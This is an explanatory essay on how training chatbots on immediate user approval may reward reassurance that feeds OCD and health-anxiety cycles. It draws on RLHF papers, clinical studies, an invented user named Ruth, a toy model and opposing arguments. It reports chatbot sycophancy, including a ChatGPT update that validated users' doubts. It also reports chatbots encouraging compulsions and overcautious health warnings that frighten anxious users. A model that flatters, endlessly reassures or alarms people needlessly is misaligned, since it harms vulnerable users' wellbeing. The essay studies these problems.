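# Training chatbots on immediate user approval: short-term relief and long-term anxiety

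## How chatbots learn from approval, and how reassurance works

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write text by predicting which words are likely to come next. After a model's basic training, companies adjust it further, in part by having people indicate which replies they like and training the model to produce more replies of that kind. Users bring the finished chatbots their worries about health, relationships and themselves. Some ask again and again for confirmation that a feared thing is not true or will not happen, in order to feel less anxious. Psychologists call this reassurance seeking, and clinical research on anxiety treats it as a habit that brings immediate relief but helps keep the fear going. If users approve of replies that bring relief, training on their approval could produce a chatbot that harms anxious people by comforting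 them.

### Preference training

Preference training adjusts a model so that it produces more of the replies people preferred. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes three steps. Developers first take a model that merely continues text and train it on examples of questions and answers until it replies as an assistant would. They then collect people's choices between alternative replies to the same prompt and use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a single score predicting how much people would like it. In the last step, the chatbot writes several replies to each of many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes the chatbot more likely to produce high-scoring replies. No person has to read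 the replies at this stage.

In one of Lambert's examples of such a choice, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one calls the panic a normal reaction, suggests one quick practice run and encourages the user to rest. If most raters pick the warmer reply, the reward model will tend to give higher scores to similar replies, and the chatbot will move towards that manner even on prompts no rater saw. Because the raters choose between whole replies, their choice does not show whether they liked the practical advice or the soothing tone.

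The raters are often hired annotators. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Some annotators read a conversation and judged its final reply. Others chatted with a character and judged each reply as it came. Meta also trained models to predict how live users would react. It used two of these predictions to choose good examples for further training: whether the user would give a reply a thumbs-up, and whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

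In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), another team at Meta, trained a reward model to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a reply with a heart. Each of the one million training records contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's reply, and whether the reply received a heart. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so the team raised the share of these messages in the training data to one in ten. A small number of reactions therefore influenced the scores of many replies. Hearts were concentrated in a few kinds of conversation, including emotional bonding with the AI, and users often gave them when ending a conversation warmly.

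OpenAI has also used live ratings. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the existing reward signals. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with, flattered or validated users beyond what the facts or their interests warranted. OpenAI's description of the fault included "validating doubts", which matters for people whose illness consists largely of doubts. A chatbot can be kind without being sycophantic, for example by acknowledging that someone is frightened without agreeing that there is something to fear.

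Approval signals, such as a rater's choice, a heart or a thumbs-up, are judgements of a reply that people make during the conversation or right after it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an essay for a machine-learning conference, point out that companies can collect these judgements cheaply and train on them easily, while the effects of a conversation over days or weeks are hard to observe. Han and colleagues, who met the same difficulty in practice, warn that very long-term signals can be much harder to model than a reaction to one reply.

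Modern chatbots are trained on more than user approval. OpenAI lists correctness, safety and agreement with its written rules among the things it considers when choosing reward signals, along with whether users like the replies. Lambert describes preference training as one part of a longer process, which now includes training on tasks with checkable answers and on feedback written by other AI models. Signals with different names can still overlap, however. In the experiments with hearts, a "helpfulness" score had the largest weight, and that score came from annotators choosing between pairs of replies.

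### The anxiety cycle

Clinicians have studied reassurance most closely in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), a disorder of intrusive thoughts and of repeated acts done to relieve the distress they cause. According to *Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026), 2.3 percent of people in the United States have OCD at some point in their lives. The repeated act may be washing, checking, or asking another person for reassurance. Asking for reassurance is also common in health anxiety, a persistent fear of serious illness.

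The cycle starts with an intrusive doubt, such as whether the door is locked or whether a chest pain is a heart problem. The doubt causes distress, so the person asks someone who might know, and the answer brings relief. Later the doubt comes back, often in a slightly different form, and the urge to ask is stronger because asking brought relief last time.

Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017), in *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, interviewed ten patients with OCD and ten with health anxiety. Sixteen of the twenty sought reassurance every day. Both groups said the benefit was usually brief. One patient with health anxiety described leaving the doctor's consulting room relieved and almost at once thinking of another question that would need another appointment. When they didn't get reassurance, most patients kept asking the same person or looked for somebody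 else. All the patients with OCD said that reassurance typically made them feel better, but only half of those with health anxiety said so. People who feel no relief may still ask again, but they have less reason to press a thumbs-up.

Psychologists explain the growing urge by negative reinforcement, in which a behaviour becomes more frequent because it removes something unpleasant, as when taking a painkiller relieves a headache. "Negative" refers to the removal and does not mean that the behaviour is bad. Christensen and Haynos (2020), in *A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders*, apply the idea to reassurance, where the answer lowers the anxiety and that relief makes the next request more likely.

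Reassurance may also keep people from learning that the consequence they fear does not occur, a long-term effect described in *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* (2020). Exposure and response prevention (ERP) tries to teach them this by having them face a feared thought or situation without doing what would bring relief. Jordan Karr, a psychologist who treats OCD and who wrote about online reassurance for the International OCD Foundation in 2026, asks clients to wait five minutes before seeking an answer and then to lengthen the delay. Karr also has clients respond to the doubt with "maybe that will happen, maybe not." By staying with the uncertainty, patients discover that the disaster or unbearable distress they predicted does not come.

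Families often make this harder out of kindness, by answering the same worry again or helping the anxious person avoid what they fear. Clinicians call such efforts to spare someone distress accommodation. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, observe that when relatives do this, symptoms often worsen and treatment often works less well. They also note that relatives get tired, lose patience or agree to stop as part of a treatment plan. A chatbot does not tire, and a user can rephrase the question until the answer fits the doubt exactly. Zaboski and colleagues present the harm from chatbots as a hypothesis, because no study had yet tested whether reassurance from an AI weakens the learning that ERP depends on. The section on clinical research discusses how well the evidence supports the cycle itself.

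### Ordinary and excessive reassurance

Still, reassurance isn't harmful in general. "We all need reassurance once in a while," Karr writes, and an answer from a friend or an expert can reduce distress and help a person move on. Christensen and Haynos give the example of someone nervous about a presentation who turns to a friend, feels calmer and gets on with it. Lambert's warm reply to the panicking presenter would help most people in the same way.

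Reassurance becomes a problem when the person still needs it after getting an answer. They doubt whether the answer was sincere, complete or based on all the facts, and ask again. Halldorsson and Salkovskis define excessive reassurance seeking as an attempt to feel more certain of being safe from harm. They contrast it with seeking support, where a person wants encouragement or help in coping with distress and talks more about the feeling than the threat. Sufferers see this distinction less clearly than clinicians do. Seven of the ten patients with health anxiety could not recall ever seeking support for their anxiety, and five of those seven saw no difference between support and reassurance.

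It is therefore hard to tell from a single message why someone is asking a question. One person may sensibly want information, while another may be asking for the fortieth time as a ritual. A correct answer will help the first person, but for the second it is accurate reassurance, which is true but may feed the habit of asking again. Accurate reassurance is a harder problem for chatbot developers than flattery or falsehood because fact-checking won't detect it.

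### A harmless mole

Ruth, an invented user, lies awake at half past eleven looking at a mole on her arm. The mole is harmless and has not changed for years. She describes it to a chatbot and asks whether it is cancer. The chatbot replies that a small, round, evenly coloured mole is usually nothing to worry about, and that she should see a doctor if it changes. The reply is true and sensible. Ruth feels better and taps the thumbs-up.

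Eight minutes later she wonders whether she described the edge properly, and asks whether melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, can ever look round. The chatbot answers that it occasionally can, but that nothing she has mentioned suggests melanoma. She relaxes again, for a shorter time. Shortly after midnight she opens a new chat and asks how often people miss the early signs. Suppose the company collects the kinds of signals described above.

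| When | What happens to Ruth | What the approval data can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 11.30 pm | She asks, reads the reply and feels relief | Her question, the reply and a thumbs-up |
| 11.38 pm | The doubt returns and she asks in new words | A second point in favour of the first reply, because she wrote again within ten minutes |
| 12.10 am | She asks a third time, in a new chat | A fresh question without its history, unless the product remembers earlier chats |
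| Three weeks later | She asks most nights and sleeps badly | Her return visits |

The thumbs-up accurately records how Ruth felt at 11.30. The second row is more troubling. Nie and colleagues took a quick further message as a sign of "engaging and satisfactory content", which is reasonable for small talk with an AI character, the product they were building. But Ruth wrote again because the reply had not settled her doubt. A developer who applied the same rule to health worries would count the return of the doubt as a success.

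Some of the missing information is available. A reward model given ten turns of history, like the one for hearts, has Ruth's first two questions in its input, and an annotator who reads the whole chat sees them too. But the judgement that the annotator gives, or that the model predicts, is still about the latest reply. The annotator is also a stranger who never had the doubt and cannot know whether Ruth slept. Anderson and colleagues describe the same gap with a user who keeps asking about ambiguous romantic signals. The comforting answer is not wrong on any one evening, and no single rating penalises its effect over several weeks.

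Counting return visits does not measure long-term benefit either. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. When the share of replies with a heart on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 percent higher. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) likewise treats daily, weekly or monthly return as a sign of usefulness, though it also says the company is improving how it measures long-term benefit, as well as whether people liked an answer in the moment. A count of active users does not distinguish Ruth, who comes back every night, from someone learning Spanish with the chatbot.

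A real patient resembles her in several respects. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a woman in her mid-twenties with generalised anxiety disorder who consulted ChatGPT several times a day in uncertain periods. She asked whether a new partner was losing interest and whether a graduate school should have replied by now. She felt more confident in the short term but trusted her own judgement less over time. She knew about sycophancy and told the chatbot to be straight with her. When it warned her that an answer would be hard to read, she found the answer more credible, but she still asked for confirmation that it was not just trying to please her. Because the report relies on one patient's account and clinical observation, it cannot show that the chatbot caused the change.

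Ruth's relief makes her more likely to ask again. It also leads her to give a thumbs-up, which makes the chatbot more likely to give similar replies. Her story is invented, so it cannot show how often this happens, how strongly such ratings influence a finished chatbot, or how much harm the asking does. It also leaves open whether the signal that trains the chatbot rewards the step that keeps the cycle going.

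## The case that approval training rewards harmful comfort

Anderson and colleagues believe that approval training rewards harmful comfort, though their essay concerns well-being in general rather than anxiety. They accept preference training for coding, summarising and looking things up, where people can judge at once whether a reply was any good. They object to relying on it for relationships, hard decisions and personal goals, where the reply someone wants to hear is often not the one that serves them best. They write that a parent does not agree to every request for candy and a therapist does not accept every story a client brings. People trust such advisers partly because they are willing to say unwelcome things.

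They use "well-being" to mean how people function and how their lives turn out, which may involve periods of discomfort. They mention an athlete who suffers in the gym and is proud of the result. ERP is uncomfortable too, and if patients rated their therapist minute by minute, the therapist would have little reason to offer it.

### Why ratings favour comfort

Anderson and colleagues argue that when raters pick the better of two replies, they give too much weight to how fast a reply eases a bad feeling and how smoothly the conversation runs. A chatbot can do well on both by agreeing, accepting the user's view of the situation and avoiding anything embarrassing. Training on these choices blurs the difference between sympathising with people and endorsing what they believe.

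That explains flattery better than it explains Ruth's evening, because what the chatbot told her about the mole was true. Accurate reassurance needs a separate argument, which the essay makes with its example of romantic signals. The comforting reply ("They're probably just busy...don't overthink it"), repeated over several weeks, can delay the user from honestly considering whether the other person is interested, "while never being penalized by any single-turn evaluation". The fortieth reply may be identical to the first, and a rater who sees only the fortieth will like it just as much.

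With ordinary preference labels, a rater choosing between two replies has no reason to mark down the kinder one for its effect a month later. Other methods can test for harmful reassurance. Anderson and colleagues propose scoring a single reply by whether it helps the user live with not knowing. Some tests also run over many turns. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) includes simulated users with OCD who repeatedly ask whether a feared outcome will happen, to test whether the chatbot keeps reassuring them.

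Even if the company learned three weeks later that Ruth was sleeping badly, it would still have to work out which of her many chats had contributed, and how much of the trouble came from her job or a noisy neighbour. This is the problem of credit assignment. Anderson and colleagues argue that feedback becomes sparser and noisier as the delay grows, so training follows the more plentiful reactions to single replies. Business pressures also favour immediate approval. A company that charges by use or sets retention targets gains when people keep talking, even if some would be better off talking less.

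The essay also blames the role that companies give their chatbots, which it calls the compliant concierge. A concierge does what the user asks unless a safety rule forbids it. This leaves little room for anything between compliance and refusal, such as gently pointing out that the user has asked the same thing six times tonight. As evidence, Anderson and colleagues cite press reports of users who told a chatbot about mounting distress and lost sleep and received the same enthusiastic replies as before. These reports show that a chatbot can fail to adjust its replies for days. But they describe people who were losing touch with reality, so they are weak evidence about people with ordinary worries. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, which also argues for judging chatbots by how a user changes over time, comes closer to Ruth's situation. It lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal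 from other people among the harms that can build up even when no message is obviously unsafe.

### A listener who does not tire

Clinicians have a related worry, which concerns the source of reassurance rather than the training. People with OCD used to ask family, friends and doctors for reassurance, and later also searched the internet. In *Generative AI and reassurance-seeking in OCD*, a letter to a journal, the Dublin psychiatrists Friars and Flynn (2025) argue that each of these sources had a limit, because people lose patience and a web page cannot adapt to the next question. A chatbot answers courteously at any hour, adapts to the wording of each question, and gives none of the social cues that normally signal "enough is enough". Cycles of asking that would once have ended on their own may therefore continue. The letter is a warning to colleagues and contains no data on patients.

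In Academy of CBT's *Assessing AI Use in CBT*, an exposure therapist says that as a new mother she asked ChatGPT so many questions about her baby's sleep and health that she recognised the habit she treats in others. She points out that a client has good reason not to ask her own mother 100 questions about one topic in a day, because the relationship might suffer. The client has no such reason to stop asking a chatbot.

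JMIR, a publisher of digital health research, posted a case much like Ruth's for clinicians to discuss. A man called Ashton used AI to check marks on his skin. He regarded it as a tool, "like a google search", and bristled when his clinician asked whether he thought of it as a friend. The AI consistently suggested that the marks were not obviously concerning. He briefly felt relieved, but he went back repeatedly and began checking again whenever he found a new mark.

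People who use a chatbot this way may also spend less time with people who would have set a limit. In *How to Talk to Patients About Their AI Use*, Torous describes a hypothetical patient with OCD and anxiety who has dropped a helpful weekly support group and now spends several hours a night talking to a chatbot. When Torous's team sent a similar vignette to more than 100 mental health clinicians, many did not ask about the amount or pattern of the patient's chatbot use.

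Zaboski and colleagues give the fullest clinical version of the argument. They use the term "therapeutic friction" for the discomfort, delay and uncertainty that a patient's surroundings leave in place. The amount of friction depends on how quickly an answer comes, how completely it settles the doubt, how closely it fits the particular fear, how much effort it takes to get, and how many times the person can get it. Chatbots reduce friction in all five ways. Zaboski and colleagues compare them to an oversized painted beak, which herring gull chicks peck harder than a parent's real one. A chatbot's answer sounds surer than that of a relative, who may hesitate when asked whether the door is locked and has limited knowledge.

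Critics of approval training also argue that a sycophantic reply can soothe someone while confirming their fear. When a user asks whether touching a door handle could have transmitted HIV, a chatbot may discuss several very unlikely routes of transmission in an even-handed tone and then offer kind words. The user feels looked after but also concludes that the question deserved serious investigation.

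Approval training is not responsible for most of this, since chatbots would be fast, cheap and tireless without it. But it does affect what a chatbot says when a user asks the same question for the fiftieth time. A supportive chatbot that declined to settle the doubt again would give the user a chance to practise living with it each time. The clinicians' argument explains why users can keep getting answers without limit, and Anderson and colleagues explain why those answers offer comfort. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), a researcher's account of three years of using ChatGPT for panic attacks, combines the two explanations, arguing that an always-available, agreeable chatbot can become a new place for repeated checking and that preference training can encourage this.

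### A toy model with invented numbers

Simple arithmetic with invented numbers illustrates what must be true for the argument to work.

Imagine a user whose worry comes back in episodes. The first episode starts at 6 points of distress, where 0 means calm. The chatbot can reply in one of two ways:

- Reply A reassures the user. It cuts distress by 4 points, but the next episode starts half a point higher.
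- Reply B is supportive but does not answer the doubt again. It cuts distress by 1 point, and the next episode starts half a point lower.

Response A to Ruth's second question would again assure her that nothing she has mentioned suggests melanoma. Response B might acknowledge that the doubt is unpleasant, remind her that she already has an answer, and suggest leaving it until morning.

Now suppose that raters reward relief, and that one point of relief is worth one unit of reward. Reply A then has a reward of 4 and B a reward of 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the two formulas that the model needs. The Bradley-Terry formula, which developers commonly use to connect rewards with choices, gives the chance that a rater prefers A. In it, exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x:

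chance of choosing A = exp(4) / (exp(4) + exp(1)) ≈ 0.95

Raters therefore choose A in about 95 of 100 comparisons. The half-point change in the next episode does not affect their choice, because it happens after they choose.

The other formula describes the chatbot after training. Developers want high rewards, but they also subtract a penalty when the model moves too far from where it started, since the reward model becomes unreliable on unfamiliar text. A number called beta sets the size of the penalty, and a smaller beta means a stronger push towards high rewards. With ideal training, the result is:

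new probability of a reply ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / beta)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give A or B, training with a beta of 1 makes the odds 20 to 1 in favour of A, which matches the raters' preference. With a beta of 0.5, the odds are about 400 to 1, so the chatbot almost never gives B, even though raters chose it in one comparison out of twenty.

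Even a slight preference among raters can have this effect. If a point of relief were worth only a tenth of a unit, raters would choose A 57 percent of the time, but training with a beta of 0.1 would produce odds of 20 to 1 in favor of A. The result also depends on how often the chatbot gave A before training. If it gave A once in a hundred replies, training with the original rewards would raise that to 17 percent with a beta of 1 and to 80 percent with a beta of 0.5. If it never gave A before training, the formula predicts that it never would afterward.

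The general rule behind these figures is that preference training makes a kind of reply more common when that kind is over-represented among the starting model's high-reward replies. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They apply the rule to agreement with users' false beliefs, but the proof covers any measurable trait of a reply, including reassurance.

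The next table shows how the user fares if the chatbot always gives the same reply.

| Episode | Distress left after A | Distress left after B | Total so far with A | Total so far with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 11 | 17 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| 8 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 30 | 26 |

In the first episode, A leaves the user with 3 points less distress than B. By the fourth, the two replies leave the same distress. Total distress is equal after seven episodes and higher under A from the eighth on, so A is the better reply for someone who asks on six evenings and then forgets the matter. The starting level of 6 does not affect this comparison, because A leaves *k* − 4 more points of distress than B in episode *k* wherever the user begins. Over *n* episodes, these differences add up to *n*(*n* − 7)/2, which is zero when *n* is 7.

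Most people care more about tonight than about next month. Economists express this with a discount factor, the weight that each episode carries relative to the one before it. With a factor of 0.9, the second episode counts for 90 percent of the first and the third for 81 percent. Weighted this way with a discount factor *d*, the extra distress under A over an unlimited run of episodes adds up to (4*d* − 3)/(1 − *d*)². B is the better reply when this total is positive, which happens whenever *d* is above 0.75. The formula puts no limits on distress, but confining it to a scale from 0 to 10 only moves the threshold to about 0.77.

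If the worry returns every night, a discount factor of 0.75 means that a night one week away counts only 13 percent as much as tonight. A rating made straight after the reply has a discount factor of zero, so later nights don't count at all.

The discount factor can also represent the chance that another episode will follow. B is then better once that chance exceeds 75 percent, which corresponds to an average of four episodes. This average is lower than seven because a few users have very long runs, and the harm from A grows faster than the number of episodes.

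### What the conclusion depends on

Approval training can harm anxious users in the way the model describes only if relief drives ratings, reassurance raises later distress, users return often, and nothing else in training corrects the result.

In the model, relief leads directly to approval. Real raters also care about accuracy, detail and tone, and a hired annotator feels no relief when the chatbot settles somebody else's doubt. Ruth does feel relief, so her thumbs-up is more likely to reflect it. Shapira and colleagues similarly conjecture that training will produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because that person may share the mistake in the prompt. In their tests, users suggested a wrong answer or disputed the chatbot's first one, and publicly available reward models scored agreement above correction, on average, for roughly 30 to 40 percent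 of prompts. Those prompts were factual questions, and none involved a user who feared the answer.

The effect of reassurance on later distress matters even more, because the case against A depends on the difference between the two replies' after-effects. In the model, this difference is one point per episode. If reassurance did no lasting harm and B still lowered the next baseline by half a point, the totals would be equal after 13 episodes instead of seven. If the difference were a tenth of a point, it would take 61. With no difference, A would always be better, and raters would be right to prefer it. The theory of negative reinforcement predicts that people will ask for reassurance more often, but not how much, if at all, their distress will rise.

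Many anxious people turn to chatbots. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had sought help with their mental health from it, as had almost half of those in severe distress. The model, however, applies only when the same person brings back the same worry. Figures on how often people seek advice come closer to showing this. The Academy of CBT article cites a survey of young people in the United States, which found that 13.1 percent had used generative AI for mental health advice. About two thirds of these users did so at least once a month, and 92.7 percent found the advice helpful. At one episode a month, seven episodes take about half a year.

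Anxious people may return to chatbots more often than others. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of patients seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital, found more chatbot use among those with anxiety disorders, even after adjusting for age and sex. Because it surveyed patients only once, it cannot show whether anxiety led to chatbot use or the reverse, and it leaves the question of reinforced reassurance seeking to future research. In Barkhuff's collection of Reddit posts about OCD and AI, one person wrote of getting so used to the chatbot that "I started using it every single day". Another found ChatGPT harder to give up than Google because it went into specifics.

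Another modest influence in training could be enough to change the result. In the toy model, a penalty of 3 units on reply A would cancel its advantage, and a slightly larger penalty would put B ahead. It is hard to know when to apply the penalty, because the words that keep Ruth's cycle going at midnight were a sensible answer at half past eleven. Companies can also add features outside training, such as a prompt to take a break. Anderson and colleagues doubt that these features will last on their own. As long as approval shapes the underlying model, they expect the features to conflict with what it learned in training and later product changes to gradually remove them.

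Chatbots already withhold harmful reassurance in some cases, but not reliably. One person in Barkhuff's study, caught in what they called an OCD loop, reported that ChatGPT one day "stopped answering my reassurance questions entirely". Another said generative AI had encouraged them to carry out their compulsions.

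## The case that approval is a sound guide, or that the fault lies elsewhere

Approval is least reliable in cases like Ruth's. Someone without an anxiety problem who asks about the same mole will usually believe the answer and go to bed, and their thumbs-up is a fair measure of the reply's quality. Defenders of preference training can say that it serves such people well and that the changes its critics want would make chatbots worse for them. Someone could also accept that chatbots harm some anxious users but blame the design of the product, or the caution that companies train into their models.

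### Comfort as the default

Anderson and colleagues present the case for training on immediate preference before answering it. Such training produces chatbots that almost anyone can use, that avoid confrontation and that give most people what they want at the time. Users might find a chatbot built around long-term well-being intrusive or moralising, and might leave. The comfort itself also has some value. In the toy model, users with six or fewer episodes of worry suffered less in total with the reassuring reply.

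Users also know things about their lives that raters and developers don't. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. Those who valued validating replies included people with trauma, low self-esteem or little support. Some said the replies had helped them recognise abuse or get through an autistic meltdown, and a few said the replies had saved their lives. One commenter was troubled by the story of a woman getting divorced who felt helped by ChatGPT although it had only flattered her. Another answered that outsiders couldn't know what she was going through, and that flattery seemed to be what she needed.

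*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) found similar gratitude in 1,482 posts from August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5. One user wrote that GPT-4o "calms me down whenever I feel down or depressed".

Some people who ask a chatbot for advice have nobody else to ask. Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for advice on health and relationships in *I had nobody to turn to*. Some lacked supportive people or could not afford professional help, and some thought a chatbot might be less prejudiced than the people they knew. Clinicians who contrast a tireless chatbot with a relative who eventually loses patience assume that there is a relative to ask. Even so, the LGBTQ+ participants used chatbots for such advice less than the others did, and sycophancy was one of their reasons.

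A grateful post written after months of use is better evidence than an immediate thumbs-up. But the people who post are not typical users, and Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 10 percent of the discussion they collected was positive about sycophancy and 9.5 percent negative. These figures are rough, because the team counted emotional words in material it had found with search terms as broad as "letter" and "press". One anxious user in the collection asked ChatGPT for statistics on illnesses. It supplied them without question and offered more, which kept the user spiralling. Noshin and colleagues conclude that eliminating sycophancy entirely may be a mistake, but they suggest using it therapeutically under professional supervision, which someone using a chatbot alone does not have.

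Even if most users are fine, a few can lose more than the rest gain. Suppose that 95 of 100 users in the toy model ask once, that the other five ask every night, and that distress stays on a scale from 0 to 10. Reassurance spares the 95 users 3 points each, or 285 in total. By the eighteenth night, each of the other five has had more than 60 extra points of distress in total, so their combined loss exceeds everyone else's gain. If all users rate every reply, those five have by then supplied 90 of the 185 ratings, so the ratings also overrepresent them. A chatbot could reassure people on the first night and change its approach by the sixth, but ratings of single replies do not train it to do so.

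Anxious people may make up a sizable share of those who ask chatbots about health. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates from earlier research that 30 to 50 percent of people who look up health questions online already have health anxiety, though the share among chatbot users may differ. It also cites Doherty-Torstrick, Walton and Fallon (2016), who found that checking symptoms online relieved people with little health anxiety and made those with a lot of it more anxious. That result partly supports the case for approval, because people who feel worse are unlikely to approve, so their ratings should steer a chatbot away from replies that alarm them. Immediate ratings would still favor replies that soothe first and do harm later.

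Anderson and colleagues propose instead that companies leave the default alone and offer at least one optional mode that developers train and test for long-term well-being. Users could pick a "coach" that challenges them or a "collaborator" that thinks a problem through with them. This answers the worry about spoiling chatbots for everyone else, but it relies on people knowing that they need the mode. Guo and colleagues report research in which fewer than 4 percent of people who searched for health information knew that the habit could be bad for them. They also cite two studies in which people with OCD waited an average of about five and thirteen years for a diagnosis. Ruth thinks she has a question about a mole, so she would have no reason to switch on a coach.

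The sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 is a practical test of how far to trust users' immediate verdicts. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went with the users and later called this "the wrong call". It said that the changes, including the new thumbs-up data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Yet user feedback also helped the company see the problem within two days of the full release. Immediate reactions can therefore expose a bad model, at least when the flattery is crude enough for people to notice, though accurate reassurance about a mole would not have caused an outcry.

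### Changing the product instead of the training

A developer could accept all of this and still not change the training. Companies can add break reminders, modes and usage limits faster than they can change what a model learns, and outsiders can inspect these features more easily. In the April episode, OpenAI first rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. It made this change late on a Sunday night, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the older model, which took about a day.

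Some of the fault may also lie in how the product was set up. One Reddit user in Noshin and colleagues' collection blamed GPT-4o's flattery on a line in its system prompt that told it to match the user's tone and "vibe". If that is right, deleting the line would be a more sensible fix than redesigning the reward signal.

American lawmakers have mostly worked at this level too. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, describe laws in force in New York, California and Hawaii, and others that take effect in nine more states in 2027. The laws' common themes are telling users that they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to crises, and not passing a chatbot off as a licensed professional. A regulator can check most of these by using the product.

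How much such features would help someone like Ruth depends on what triggers them. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a pop-up for long sessions that reads "is this a good time for a break?" and has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Ruth's three short visits might never trigger it. Anderson and colleagues describe a feature that would suit her better, in which the chatbot detects repeated requests for reassurance, slows down, points out the pattern and offers a different mode. This would require memory of her earlier chats, though, and OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

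Anderson and colleagues reply that approval training will keep working against such features. Their point is stronger for coach modes and system prompts than for timers and daily limits. A timer or a daily limit works outside the model, so the model's training can't weaken it. But the model still writes the words in a coach mode or under a system prompt, so its training can affect them. In one version of the toy model, training made the reassuring reply 20 times as likely as the supportive alternative, so an instruction would have to multiply the odds of the alternative by 20 to make the two equally likely.

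Commercial testing could also weaken a feature. OpenAI compares versions of ChatGPT partly by thumbs-up ratings, users' choices between replies and patterns of use. A feature that stops ChatGPT from reassuring Ruth a third time could score worse on all of them, and a company that trusted the scores would weaken it. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when such tests look good, which should help if the company keeps its promise. Anderson and colleagues give no example of a safeguard lost this way, so their reply is a prediction. The April episode gives it some support, because OpenAI still replaced the model after the new system prompt had reduced the harm.

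Companies don't always make product changes openly, either. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) examines 61,846 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026. About 8 percent of the interpretable posts were mainly about such changes, including model switching, safety mechanisms and altered settings. Users often complained that the model had become more rigid or less capable. Someone in the middle of a conversation can find it as hard to tell why the replies have changed as to tell which replies a reward model scores highly.

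Developers also need a way to tell whether a safeguard works. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings that a browser extension added to conversations with ChatGPT and Claude. Participants rated how helpful the warnings were, but those ratings don't show whether a warning was correct or whether anyone behaved differently afterwards. OpenAI would have the same problem if it judged its break reminder by how many people clicked "This was helpful". Choosing safeguards by their ratings would repeat the reliance on user approval that they were meant to correct.

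A company can use both approaches. OpenAI later worked with mental health experts to train ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress and calm conversations down, and it also added crisis hotlines, switching between models and break reminders.

### When caution does the harm

Guo and colleagues argue that companies, partly for fear of liability, train chatbots to be overly cautious about health, and that the resulting warnings frighten and harm people with OCD and health anxiety. A frightened person may have needless tests, damage their skin with washing, or avoid a clinic for fear of contamination and miss treatment they need. Approval training would not be the main cause of this harm, and it might even reduce it if people dislike being frightened.

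To look for such replies, the team wrote 21 questions based on the worries of two of its members, who have or have had OCD. In August 2025 they put the questions to the public versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen-235B, without mentioning any diagnosis. One team member then read the replies in shuffled order, with the chatbots' names hidden, and gave each one or more of eleven tags. One tag marked advice to see a doctor about a minimal concern, and another marked advice to watch for symptoms of an improbable illness. A second person labelled ten replies as a check. The last column below shows their agreement as kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

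| What the reply does | Gemini | GPT-5 | Qwen | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests an unnecessary medical visit | 52% | 19% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Advises checking for symptoms | 24% | 14% | 14% | 0.09 |
| Acknowledges that the risk is low | 62% | 95% | 100% | 0.62 |
| Reassures the user directly | 24% | 52% | 57% | 0.58 |
| Offers help with anxiety | 0% | 24% | 24% | 0.62 |

In one question, the user wasn't sure whether a dog that passed close by had touched them. Gemini advised treating any skin the dog's saliva might have touched and contacting medical authorities about rabies at once. GPT-5 and Qwen correctly called the risk very low, but they explained why at length and did not mention that the doubt itself might be a sign of OCD.

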